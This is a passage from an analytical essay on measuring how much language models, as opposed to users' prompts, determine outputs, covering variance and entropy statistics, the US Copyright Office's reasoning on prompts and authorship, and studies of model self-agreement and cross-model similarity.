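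The creativity study had enough runs to separate all four. In December 2025, it asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each of 10 versions of the prompt 100 times on each model. One version was a plain request. Five used techniques such as giving an example or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and four made minor changes such as rewording the request or adding spelling mistakes. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and "fluency" was the number of ideas in an output.

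One column of the table gives the published shares, with the fluency interaction filled in by subtraction. The other two are approximate recalculations from the study's tables of means and standard deviations, and each column leaves out part of the data.

| Source of variation | Originality | Originality without three prompts | Fluency | Fluency without GPT 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 66% | 51.25% | 14% |
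| Prompt | 36.43% | 9% | 4.22% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | 7% | 10.83% | 11% |
| Within-model | 10.56% | 18% | 33.70% | 70% |

How much a model decides is better measured by the share of variance that comes from differences between models on a fixed request than by the model's share of the total. Fixing the request removes the prompt term, which is the same for every model, but both the model term and the interaction still make models differ. On a typical single prompt, differences between models account for (40.94 + 12.07) / (40.94 + 12.07 + 10.56), or about 83%, of the variance in originality, and about 65% of the variance in fluency.

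These figures are averages over all the prompts, but the models differed much more on some prompts than on others. The variance in originality between models was 0.112 for the prompt about the most creative person and 0.037 for the plain request. Grok 4.1 ranked first on the "most creative person" prompt and as low as eleventh on others.

### What the shares depend on

All ten prompts asked for uses for a bottle, so the prompt's share measures the effect of making that one request in different ways, not the effect of a person's instructions in general. None of the prompts told the models how many ideas to give, and one sentence specifying a number would probably have had a large effect on fluency.

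The shares also depend heavily on which prompts and models the researchers included. On average, the models gave clearly more original ideas on three of the ten prompts than on the other seven, and without those three the prompt's share of originality falls from 36% to about 9%. Much of the model's share of fluency comes from GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2, two closely related models from one company. Each gave more than 150 ideas on average, while no other model averaged more than 49, and without them the model's share falls from 51% to about 14%.

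The mixed model assumes that every AI model varies equally from run to run, so the within-model share also hides how much the models differ in this respect. GPT 5.1 alone produced about 61% of the within-model variance in fluency. The two Qwen 3 models also varied more than average, and the other nine varied less, most of them far less.

The study resampled its runs to get a 95% interval of 40.25% to 41.60% for the model's share of originality. This interval shows how precisely it measured these 12 models on these 10 prompts. The uncertainty for models in general is much larger. If the 12 were a random sample from a normally distributed population, the true variance between models could be from half to almost three times the estimate, even with unlimited runs. With the other components held fixed, that would put the model's share between about 26% and 67%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language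 Models* (2026), which compared six models, describes its own estimates of this kind as indicative rather than precise.

Messing avoids the issue by treating models as fixed, because people usually pick them on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of models. That fits the question of what would change if a user switched between the listed tools. But a claim about how much "AI models" decide does generalise to a population, and a dozen commercial products are not a random sample of it.

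The other major limitation is that originality and fluency are scores, not choices, so two models can get the same originality score with completely different ideas. Some studies compare the meaning of whole texts numerically, which a later section covers. To use the mixed model for a choice, a researcher can record 1 if the program uses Redis and 0 if it doesn't. For the three versions of Claude in Amplifying's comparison, the model then accounts for about 21% of the variance, compared with 16% of the entropy. Neither figure is wrong, but researchers should state which measure they used.

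### How few runs create false differences

Suppose five identical models each choose Redis with a probability of 50%, and a researcher runs each one three times. Each observed proportion can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its standard deviation is √(0.25 / 3), or about 0.29. The models would therefore seem to differ by tens of percentage points despite being identical. In 21% of such experiments, at least one model would choose Redis every time and at least one other would never choose it.

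For proportions, if p̂ is the proportion of R runs in which a model chose Redis, the researcher corrects for chance by computing p̂(1 − p̂) / (R − 1) for each model and subtracting the average from the observed variance between models. In this example, the amount subtracted averages exactly 0.083, which leaves zero on average. The correction is right on average with as few as two runs per model, although any single result can be far off.

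Measures based on entropy have the same problem. A few runs tend to miss some of the options a model would choose, which makes its choices look more predictable than they are. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) gives approximate formulas for the resulting underestimate, both for overall entropy and for entropy within groups. The pooled entropy is only slightly too low because it uses the runs from all the models. Each model's own entropy is too low by much more because it uses only that model's few runs. The cross-model divergence is the pooled entropy minus the models' own entropy, so it comes out too high.

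For M models, K options and N runs in total, the divergence comes out too high by approximately

(M − 1)(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives this formula for mutual information in nats, which removes the ln 2. With five models and three options, the numerator is 8. With three runs per model, N is 15 and the false divergence is about 0.38 bits. Bias in the within-model entropy adds 0.48 bits, and bias in the pooled entropy subtracts 0.10. Ten runs per model reduce the false divergence to 0.12 bits, and 100 reduce it to 0.012.

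The standard correction subtracts this amount from the measured divergence. The Redis comparison had 77 answers from three versions of Claude. If they were spread evenly, the formula gives 0.019 bits, and subtracting that from the measured 0.157 leaves most of the divergence, 0.138 bits. If the answers were also independent, three identical versions would produce an uncorrected divergence of 0.157 bits or more less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

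The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it is least accurate when there are few runs, which is when the researcher most needs it. If five identical models choose among three equally likely options, three runs per model produce an average false divergence of 0.52 bits. The formula gives 0.38, so subtracting it still leaves 0.14 bits of false divergence. If the models instead always choose the same option, there is no false divergence, and the subtraction gives −0.38 bits, which is impossible. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same problem in a different setting, where the correction produced values as low as −3.169 bits. The right value of K can also be unclear. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) points out that counting only the options that have appeared tends to give too small a number, because rare ones may not have appeared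 yet.

Shuffling the model names provides a check that doesn't depend on the formula. A program randomly reassigns the names among the outputs for one request, recomputes the divergence, and repeats this a few thousand times. The shuffled values show how much divergence to expect by chance if the models don't differ. If the real value is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the researcher has no good evidence that the models differ. Subtracting the average shuffled value also removes the bias when the models are identical, but it subtracts too much when each model is consistent and the models differ from each other.

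### How many runs are enough

With 100 runs per model, the standard error of a proportion near 50% is 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 7. That is enough to detect a difference of 20 points fairly reliably, but not one of 5. An agent that makes the same choice in every one of a small number of runs may still choose differently in others. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, one agent sent the identifier out as a number in all 15 runs, but its true rate of choosing text could still have been as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

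Repeating a run doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the prompt, so more runs aren't always the best use of a budget. Messing analysed a benchmark in which models judged whether answers were safe. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error of the average rating by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs of each combination cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

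But this advice is for estimating an average, and divergence is a measure of spread. The false divergence is positive on every request, so averaging over 1,000 requests with three runs each gives a precise estimate that is too high. Many requests with a few runs each can work if the researcher uses the correction for proportions. Without that correction, or if the researcher uses entropy, each request needs enough runs to make the bias small. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot to see where the variation is, which seems sensible here too.

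Nguyen and Ahmad compared the differences between 12 models on each survey question with the variation within each model across repeated runs and reworded instructions. The variation within the model was larger in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs they could measure. They added the standard deviations from rerunning and rewording, which overstates the total variation if the two are independent, so the true count is probably somewhat lower. It would still be a mistake to treat a single answer from each model as its position.

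The same applies to comparisons over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. They also checked how often the same version's answers changed when it was asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If the answers from two versions differ no more often than that, there may be no real difference between the versions.

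### Stating a requirement or leaving it out

Yang and colleagues ran nearly the full protocol, but they measured whether models met requirements, not which of several equally good options they chose. The three tasks in their main experiment were travel advice, product descriptions and code explanations. Each task had 20 requirements, such as mentioning visa rules or opening with a summary. Each prompt stated 10 and left out the other 10. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated as often as it was omitted, which gave them a control for each one.

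GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini were on average 22.6% less accurate on a requirement when the prompt left it out, but in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of outputs. This rate was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, it was 65.2%. Developers were often writing down what the models would have done anyway, and removing those lines would have made the prompt less specific without changing the output much.

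How a model handled an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Editing an instruction about something else may therefore change a model's default for an unstated requirement, which is another reason to keep the whole prompt the same.

The researchers then compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Accuracy fell in 22.9% of cases when the version changed. Falls of more than 20% happened even in minor updates and were more common for unstated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce easy-to-skim product descriptions.

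Some of the smaller drops in accuracy are probably due to chance. The study counted changes of less than 1% as stable, but each task had only 100 test inputs, so accuracy could easily shift by a few points with no change in the model. The large drops are much harder to explain by chance. The study reports only declines as regressions, whereas cross-model divergence would count a change in either direction.

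Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning. The models met unstated requirements less often on these tasks, in 25.1% of cases, but large falls after an update were again more common for unstated requirements (4.3%) than for stated ones (2.3%). Nobody else seems to have replicated the study.

More recent work supports part of the result. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), the share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that passed automatic checks rose from 50.79% to 94.40% when the prompt spelled out what a response had to contain. The effect was smaller in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), where stating the requirements reduced the average failure rate of eight models from 52% to 43%. Both suggest that omitted requirements still matter with current models, but neither paper tests whether updates change unstated behaviour more than stated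 behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Claude and found changes in output format and programming language, but it was a small manual check. One function passed every test on the first day and failed one the next day with the same version, so some of the differences between versions may not have been caused by the change of version.

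## What a model's agreement with itself does and does not show

Repeated runs of one model show how large a difference between models chance alone could produce. They don't reliably show that the user lacked control when the outputs vary, or that the request was clear when the outputs all agree. The US Copyright Office has used a version of the first inference, and several methods for checking AI-written code rely on the second.

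### The Copyright Office's argument from varying outputs

US copyright protects only what a human author created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the AI systems then generally available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the resulting picture.

The Office illustrated this by asking Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also gave a long list of instructions on weather, lighting and composition. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt asked for. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, colouring, size or pose, so Gemini supplied those details. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

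The Copyright Office relies mainly on these mismatches between prompt and picture to show that the system determined most of what the picture expressed. It adds that identical prompts can produce different outputs, which "further indicates a lack of human control". When the Office ran the cat prompt again, it got a very different cat. In its view, the system interprets the user's directions differently each time, and a user who keeps revising a prompt is only "re-rolling" the dice.

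If the same prompt produces a tabby on one run and a Siamese on the next, the prompt didn't determine the kind of cat. But this variation doesn't show that the model has any preference between them, or that the user would have had more control if every run had produced a tabby.

The Copyright Office doesn't treat unpredictability as decisive. Some commenters pointed out that Jackson Pollock couldn't control exactly where his paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. It wrote that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". So variation between outputs is useful evidence about human control only if it increases as that control decreases.

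The argument from gaps has critics too. The Office accepts that using AI to remove an unwanted object from a scene doesn't affect copyright. The law firm Perkins Coie objects that such a tool also has to generate whatever fills the empty space, and that the Office doesn't explain why the tool's users have any more control.

### What a fixed seed changes

Image generators start from random noise determined by a number called the seed. Someone who repeats a prompt with the same seed gets nearly the same picture. If the Office had been able to use one seed for both cat pictures, it would have seen almost the same cat twice and lost the variation it used as evidence, even though the prompt still would not have specified the breed. Someone who chooses seed 123 doesn't know which cat it will produce unless they have already tried it, in which case they are selecting among outputs.

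The Copyright Office notes in its technical background that even systems with a seed setting can't always guarantee perfect consistency, and its analysis of prompts refers back to this only in a footnote. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the point much more weight. According to the summary, seeds give partial control, which falls short of authorship because consistency isn't guaranteed. That can hardly be the Office's whole reason, because perfectly reliable seeds would then turn prompt writers into authors, even though their prompts would specify no more about the cat than before.

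Fixing the seed lets a user change one phrase in the prompt, see roughly what that phrase does to the picture, and correct it. This gives the user more control because they can adjust the request in response to the output, but getting the same picture twice does not add control by itself.

Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian (2025) suggest that an artist could support a copyright claim by showing that they tried to predict the tool's outputs, which moves as much of the randomness as possible from the AI to the artist's own decisions. Prediction is probably closer to control than repetition is, but it isn't the same thing, because a user who knows a model well may correctly predict a default they didn't ask for and don't want.

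### Selecting among outputs

Users can also generate many outputs and keep the one they like. One commenter told the Copyright Office that this is no different from a painter adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel until it stops somewhere pleasing.

Authorship by adoption is the idea that someone can become the author of an accident by accepting it. It goes back to a 1951 case about engravings, in which a court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. The Office rejects adoption as a sufficient basis for copyright in AI outputs. It agrees with a comment from the Kernochan Center, a law and arts research centre, that choosing a single output "is not itself a creative act". Another commenter, the law professor Daniel Gervais, argued that someone who goes into a gallery wanting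 a picture of an elephant at sunset doesn't become the painter by finding one.

The Copyright Office treats selecting and arranging several outputs differently. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Office accepted copyright in the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, which combined a person's text with images generated by Midjourney, but not in the individual images.

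The reply on selection doesn't settle who influenced the outcome, though it may be good copyright law. Gervais's buyer decided what hangs on their wall without painting the elephant. Likewise, a user who rejects seven cats and keeps the eighth because it is a tabby has decided the coat pattern, even though the prompt never mentioned it.

Users can decide only a limited amount by regenerating and choosing among outputs. Suppose a picture has several independent features, each with two equally likely options. Getting three of them right by regenerating takes 8 attempts on average, and getting ten right takes 1,024. Picking one of n outputs to the same prompt contributes at most log₂ n bits, so choosing from eight contributes at most 3 bits. Selection therefore gives users control over a few features they care about and leaves the rest to the system. A measurement based on each model's first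 output misses this contribution, but users don't contribute in this way when they run a coding tool once and keep the program.

### What courts have said since

No court appears to have decided whether varying outputs show a lack of human control. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a machine can't be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Stephen Thaler had claimed no human contribution, the appeals court didn't have to say how much would be enough, as Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) points out.

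*Allen v. Perlmutter* could come closer. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with Midjourney, edited it in Photoshop and sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) summarises the Office's request for judgment without a trial, which argues that prompts are ideas or instructions, that the system determines the final expression, and that repeated effort is no substitute for human creation. Brooks doesn't list variation between outputs from the same prompt among the Office's arguments. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) says the case is still pending, with both sides asking for judgment.

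According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, a Munich court denied protection to AI-generated images for a different reason: they were too generic and nobody had reworked them. The court left open the possibility that such images could be protected if a person contributes substantially to the creative process.

### When a model keeps writing the same program

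The opposite inference is common in research on code generation. Some methods have a model write several programs for one task, run them on the same inputs and group those that give the same results. If there is more than one group, the method treats the task description as vague and asks the user a question. If there is only one, it treats the description as clear enough and returns a program.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* tested that assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, three models from 2025. It used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, along with versions whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made vague. The main one was MBPP, a collection of 378 short Python problems in the edition used here. Its vague versions were ambiguous, left out requirements or contained contradictions. (No program can satisfy a truly contradictory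 description, so those tasks aren't underspecified in the sense used here.)

Vagueness made the models less consistent on average. The study measured inconsistency as the chance that two programs for the same task would give different results on a random test input. That chance rose 2.79-fold, though the figure seems to cover only Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, all ten programs behaved identically on the tests. Leaving out the contradictory tasks doesn't change that range.

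When a model's ten programs for a vague request all do the same thing, the study calls this semantic collapse. The collapse is benign if that behaviour is what the original task's author intended, and detrimental if it isn't. A researcher can't tell which it is from the outputs alone, because the programs agree with each other in both cases.

One task in the original MBPP, with no vagueness added, asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "cat", the answer could reasonably be 7.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number, whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests accept only the largest whole number. Someone looking only at the model's agreement with itself could not have known that the task's author meant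 something else.

Detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks with their original descriptions and 23% to 55% of the vague ones. The 55% comes from tasks with contradictory descriptions. When someone removes a requirement from a description, a program that ignores the requirement isn't wrong by that description. The rate for those tasks is therefore closer to a measure of how often programs differ from what one author wanted than of how often they are wrong. The count also includes ordinary failures. On LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult competition problems, 18% to 32% of the original tasks showed detrimental collapse, and vagueness hardly changed the rate. In many of those cases, the model probably couldn't solve the problem and failed in the same way each time.

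The same degree of agreement can therefore mean different things. On the vague version of HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ten programs behaved identically for 86.6% of tasks. At least one program passed all the tests for 92.8% of tasks, so most of that agreement was on the intended behaviour. The descriptions still included examples of inputs and outputs, which partly made up for the missing information. On the MBPP tasks with missing requirements, the ten programs agreed for 66.1% of tasks, but at least one passed all the tests for only 45.9%. On at least 20% of those tasks, the programs agreed on behaviour that the task's author didn't intend.

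The study also simulated a method that asks questions only when programs disagree, with a second model playing a user who knew the intended program. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. But for 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, the programs already agreed on an unintended behaviour at the start, so the method asked no questions. After one round of questions, the programs agreed on an unintended behaviour for 37.3% of the tasks. The questions came from differences among the model's own programs, and resolving those differences sometimes left the programs agreeing on the wrong behaviour.

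These results come from artificially vague requests for small Python functions, and newer models may ask questions more often or interpret requests better. The tests may also have missed some differences in behaviour, which would make the models look more consistent than they are. Still, the study found many clear cases in which a model agreed with itself on a vague request, so agreement alone does not show that a request is well specified.

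### How many agreeing runs are enough

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* draws programs from a model one at a time and stops as soon as one behaves differently from the first, because a single difference proves that the model hasn't collapsed. If no difference appears after a fixed number of programs, k, the paper counts the task as collapsed, though no number of programs that behave the same can prove this.

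The study gives a formula for how large k has to be. It depends on ε, the largest chance of a different program that the researcher is willing to miss, and δ, the acceptable risk of being wrong about it:

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the true chance of a different program is ε, the chance of seeing none in k independent runs is (1 − ε)ᵏ. The formula gives the smallest k that makes this chance at most δ.

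With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, k is about 300. The study estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 this many times per task on MBPP would cost over $391, compared with $13.04 for ten runs per task. It used ten by default, as a compromise between cost and reliability, and never more than 25. By the same formula, if ten programs all agree, the model could still write a different kind of program up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. If 25 agree, the limit is 11%.

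Qwen3-32B appeared to have collapsed to one reading on 73.0% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks after ten programs, but on only 23.8% after 25. A second reading that appears in 5% of programs would produce this kind of drop, because it would be missing from 60% of samples of ten but only 28% of samples of 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell much less, from 59.8% to 52.6%, so its preferences seem to be firmer.

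Temperature also affects how often a model agrees with itself. When the researchers raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP fell from 15.1% to 10.3%. Users often don't choose the temperature, and an operator who lowers it makes the model agree with itself more often without making anyone's request clearer, just as fixing the seed does for an image generator.

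### What repeated runs can't say about who decided

The variation in a model's outputs across repeated runs of the same request is the noise level for comparing models. But neither high nor low variation shows whether the user or the model made a choice. The user's instructions can lead to identical outputs or varied ones, and so can the model's own decisions when the user leaves the matter open.

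| | Outputs agree | Outputs vary |
|---|---|---|
| User settled the matter | "Use Redis" | "Pick one of these three caches at random" |
| User left it open | The model has a firm default | The model has no firm default |

Requests for a random pick show most clearly that varied answers don't always mean the user lacks control. Someone who asks for a simulated die roll wants different results from identical prompts, and a model that always answers "four" isn't following the instruction. Misaki and Akiba (2025) studied similar requests, in which the prompt gives a set of options and the probability of each. They found that models often fail to match the probabilities and give only a limited set of answers. This makes a model agree with itself more often, but it reduces the user's control.

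### Whether a random pick counts as influence

Suppose a model has no preference between Redis and the service's own memory, and picks each one half the time. If a programmer gets Redis, it's debatable whether the model influenced that outcome.

The argument against calling this a decision is that the model picked Redis by chance. Nothing about the model favoured Redis, and another model with the same even odds would have been just as likely to use it. The International Trademark Association made a similar point about authorship in a comment to the Copyright Office. It thought it obvious that a picture whose pixels a program had coloured at random would not be a work of authorship. On this view, nobody chose Redis, just as nobody composes such a picture.

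The case for counting chance starts from the programmer, whose program uses Redis even though they didn't ask for it. No instruction settled the choice, and the AI system includes the software that makes the random draw, so the result counts as residual influence. A random draw still takes the decision away from the person. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* goes further, suggesting that unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for genuinely new behaviour and for AI that acts as an agent. The case for counting chance doesn't need that claim, because a system can settle a choice without being an agent.

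The disagreement shrinks if we distinguish a model's odds of picking each option from the pick it makes on a given run. Training and instructions shape the odds, and chance determines only the individual pick. A model that picks Redis 90% of the time has a preference, even though any single pick is random. The biases that Misaki and Akiba found suggest that a model's odds are rarely neutral, even when someone tells it what odds to use.

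For K options, all of which satisfy the request, this separation can be written exactly:

log₂ K = [log₂ K − H(p)] + H(p)

The left side is the request's latitude. The part in brackets is the model's lean, or how far its odds are from an even split, and H(p) is the entropy left to chance. In the Redis comparison, the latitude is 1 bit, the average lean of the three versions of Claude is 0.186 bits, and chance accounts for the other 0.814. The system's share is therefore the full bit if chance counts as its influence, and 0.186 bits if it doesn't. Cross-model divergence, the part of the lean that differs between versions, is 0.157 bits. A model that always makes the same choice has a lean of 1 bit and leaves nothing to chance, so for firm defaults it doesn't matter whether chance counts.

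This calculation treats an even split as neutral, which is debatable. If the researcher divides "anything else" into three options, an even split gives Redis only 25%, and both the latitude and the lean change. Users may not want an even split, either.

Which view is more useful depends on the scale. If a model picks Redis 70% of the time, a million independent requests will almost certainly produce programs that use Redis between 69.8% and 70.2% of the time. Chance averages out at that scale, so it makes sense to ignore it when the concern is AI's effect on an economy. But a company that asks once for a plan and carries it out gets only one draw. If nobody there considers the alternatives, a random pick determines the plan as fully as a firm preference would.

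## How alike different models are on open-ended requests

A program either uses Redis or it doesn't, so a researcher can count how often each model chooses it. Poems and advertising slogans are much harder to sort into options, so most researchers compare whole texts instead. Several studies of this kind have concluded that different models write very similar things, but the significance of that conclusion depends on how similar responses to the same request would be anyway.

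### Turning texts into numbers

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b measures how closely their directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some studies report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

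A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline, which is the similarity to expect if the models had made different choices. Different embedding models give different values for the same texts. One set of responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected had an average similarity of 0.805 under OpenAI's embedding model and 0.831 under Google's. Two answers to the same request will also share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, so they will be fairly similar even if their ideas are completely different.

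### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests that users had sent to GPT-4 models and ran their main tests on 100 of them. These included requests for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and for a short description of a range of iPhone cases.

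They also had three people rate how open each request was. In 35% of the ratings, the rater thought there were more than 20 different reasonable answers, and in another 47%, between 3 and 20. A request with more than 20 equally good answers has a latitude of over 4.3 bits, so the models had plenty of room to differ.

Jiang and colleagues sent each request 50 times to each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, though three different companies made these models.

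Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions of the cases. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos, though this is weaker evidence because the same company made both. Paraphrasing a request didn't prevent this kind of overlap.

The models' responses also varied only slightly more when people thought a request was more open. In a comparison of 42 models, responses had an average similarity of 0.800 if at least one person had said the request allowed more than 20 answers, and 0.837 if nobody had. How much latitude people think a request gives seems to be a poor guide to how much models' answers will vary.

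### How similar different ideas already are

Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity between responses to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Such responses can have very little in common. One might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other an answer about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two people who answered the same question would also score far above 0.2, so this comparison doesn't show that 0.8 is unusually high for responses to the same request.

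Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same request with different ideas. For example, one response to a request about time might compare it to a river and another to a thief. They took responses from 43 of the original study's models and identified different ideas in two ways. First, a language model labeled each of 100 responses to each of 15 requests with one core idea. Second, a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings of responses to 50 requests. The median similarity between responses with different ideas was 0.703 by the first method and 0.723 by the second.

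The threshold of 0.8 is much less demanding than it looks, since between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed it, depending on the method. The baseline also varied between requests, from 0.26 to 0.90 with the clustering method, so the same threshold is stricter for some requests than for others.

Similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea. For the median request, a pair of responses that shared an idea had higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

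An effect remains after this correction. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs of responses by the same model passed the 0.8 threshold, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This supports the claim that individual models repeat themselves, but it provides little evidence on whether different models resemble each other more than expected from the baseline.

Another result from the original study does compare models. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 responses, 50 from each of the 25 models, then picked out the 50 most alike and counted how many models had written them. If every model answered in its own distinct way, the count would be 1. The average was about 8. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the result is somewhat closer to complete separation than to complete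 mixing. Nobody has measured the same count for 25 people answering 50 times each.

The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. For example, it calls the pairs from different requests a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. It isn't clear whether this wording is a response to the criticism.

### Metaphors about time

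Jiang and colleagues illustrated their finding with a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the responses in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a plot like this discards most of the information, keeping less than a fifth of the variation in the responses Jiang and colleagues had collected.

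They then had a language model read the responses and record what each one compared time to. Of the 2,150 responses from the original study's 43 models, 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. In their own set, which came from mostly newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. So the description of two groups was wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more alike, because one idea dominates.

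Labelling the responses by their ideas lets us use the entropy formulas from earlier. If 90.2% of responses mention a river, the pooled entropy of "river or no river" is 0.46 bits, and the divergence between the models on that choice can't be larger. It could be much smaller, because the 9.8% without a river might be spread evenly over all the models. The labels seem reliable enough. A second copy of the labelling model read 100 responses from each set without seeing the first copy's labels, and their river labels matched for 98 of the original responses and all 100 of the newer ones. However, both copies are the same model, so they could make the same mistakes.

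Responses about time are unusually alike. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics in advance, including love, food and the Internet, and had the language model label 100 sampled responses on each topic, twice. The most common idea accounted for 68% of responses about time and 72% of those about change, but less than 25% of those about silence, food, hope, beauty and nature. An estimate of models' similarity based on the river example would be far too high for most of these topics.

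### Diversity within models, between models and in the pool

Only the part of a pool's diversity that lies between models reflects the effect of changing the model. To separate it from the diversity within models, Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to compare the species in one plot of land with those in a whole forest. They measured the diversity of a set of responses by its average cosine distance, a quantity called Rao's quadratic entropy. If each model contributes the same number of responses, it splits exactly, just as entropy did:

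pooled diversity = diversity within models + diversity between models

The two parts depend on two averages. Let w be the average similarity between two responses from the same model, and c the average similarity between responses from different models. With M models and many responses from each,

within = 1 − w

between = (1 − 1/M)(w − c)

High similarity between models is therefore not enough to show low divergence. If c and w are both 0.8, the models are interchangeable on this measure and the between-model part is zero. But if c is 0.8 and each model always repeats its own answer exactly, w is 1 and all the diversity in the pool comes from differences between models. Jiang and colleagues found that w was usually above 0.8 and c ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so the between-model part was probably small but not zero.

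Schaeffer and colleagues report enough data to calculate the split for their 15 models. Averaged over the 12 metaphor topics, diversity was 0.191 within models and 0.341 in the pool, which leaves 0.150 between models, or 44% of the total. These averages imply a c of about 0.65, compared with 0.805 for w. By this measure, the models were clearly distinguishable, even though each was repetitive and they often used the same ideas.

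Part of that 44% may reflect format more than ideas. On the topic of time, three Gemini models listed several metaphors in more than 80% of their responses, while the five OpenAI models never did. A list and a single sentence will have different embeddings even if both begin by comparing time to a river. Offering a list is itself a choice, but a user who asked for "a metaphor" might reasonably call it a failure to follow the instruction. Embeddings can't separate differences in format from differences in ideas, so a researcher who wants to know which choices depend on the model still has to read the texts and record each choice.

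### What rewording the request changes

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five other versions of the metaphor request. In the first three, they asked respectively for a creative metaphor, an original one without clichés, and one from an unexpected domain. In the fourth, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In the fifth, they told it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then do something different.

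All five versions increased the diversity of the pool. The poet version had the largest effect, raising diversity from 0.341 to 0.443. The instruction to avoid what other models would write had the smallest, an increase of about 10%.

The gain came from more variation within each model. To compare the models with each other, Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's responses into a single direction and measured how spread out those directions were. Compared with the plain request, the spread was 3% to 12% smaller under four of the five versions, including the poet version, and 4% larger under the fifth.

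The exact between-model part for the poet version isn't reported, but it can be estimated. If every model's responses are about equally scattered, an assumption that fits the plain request well, the split changes roughly as follows.

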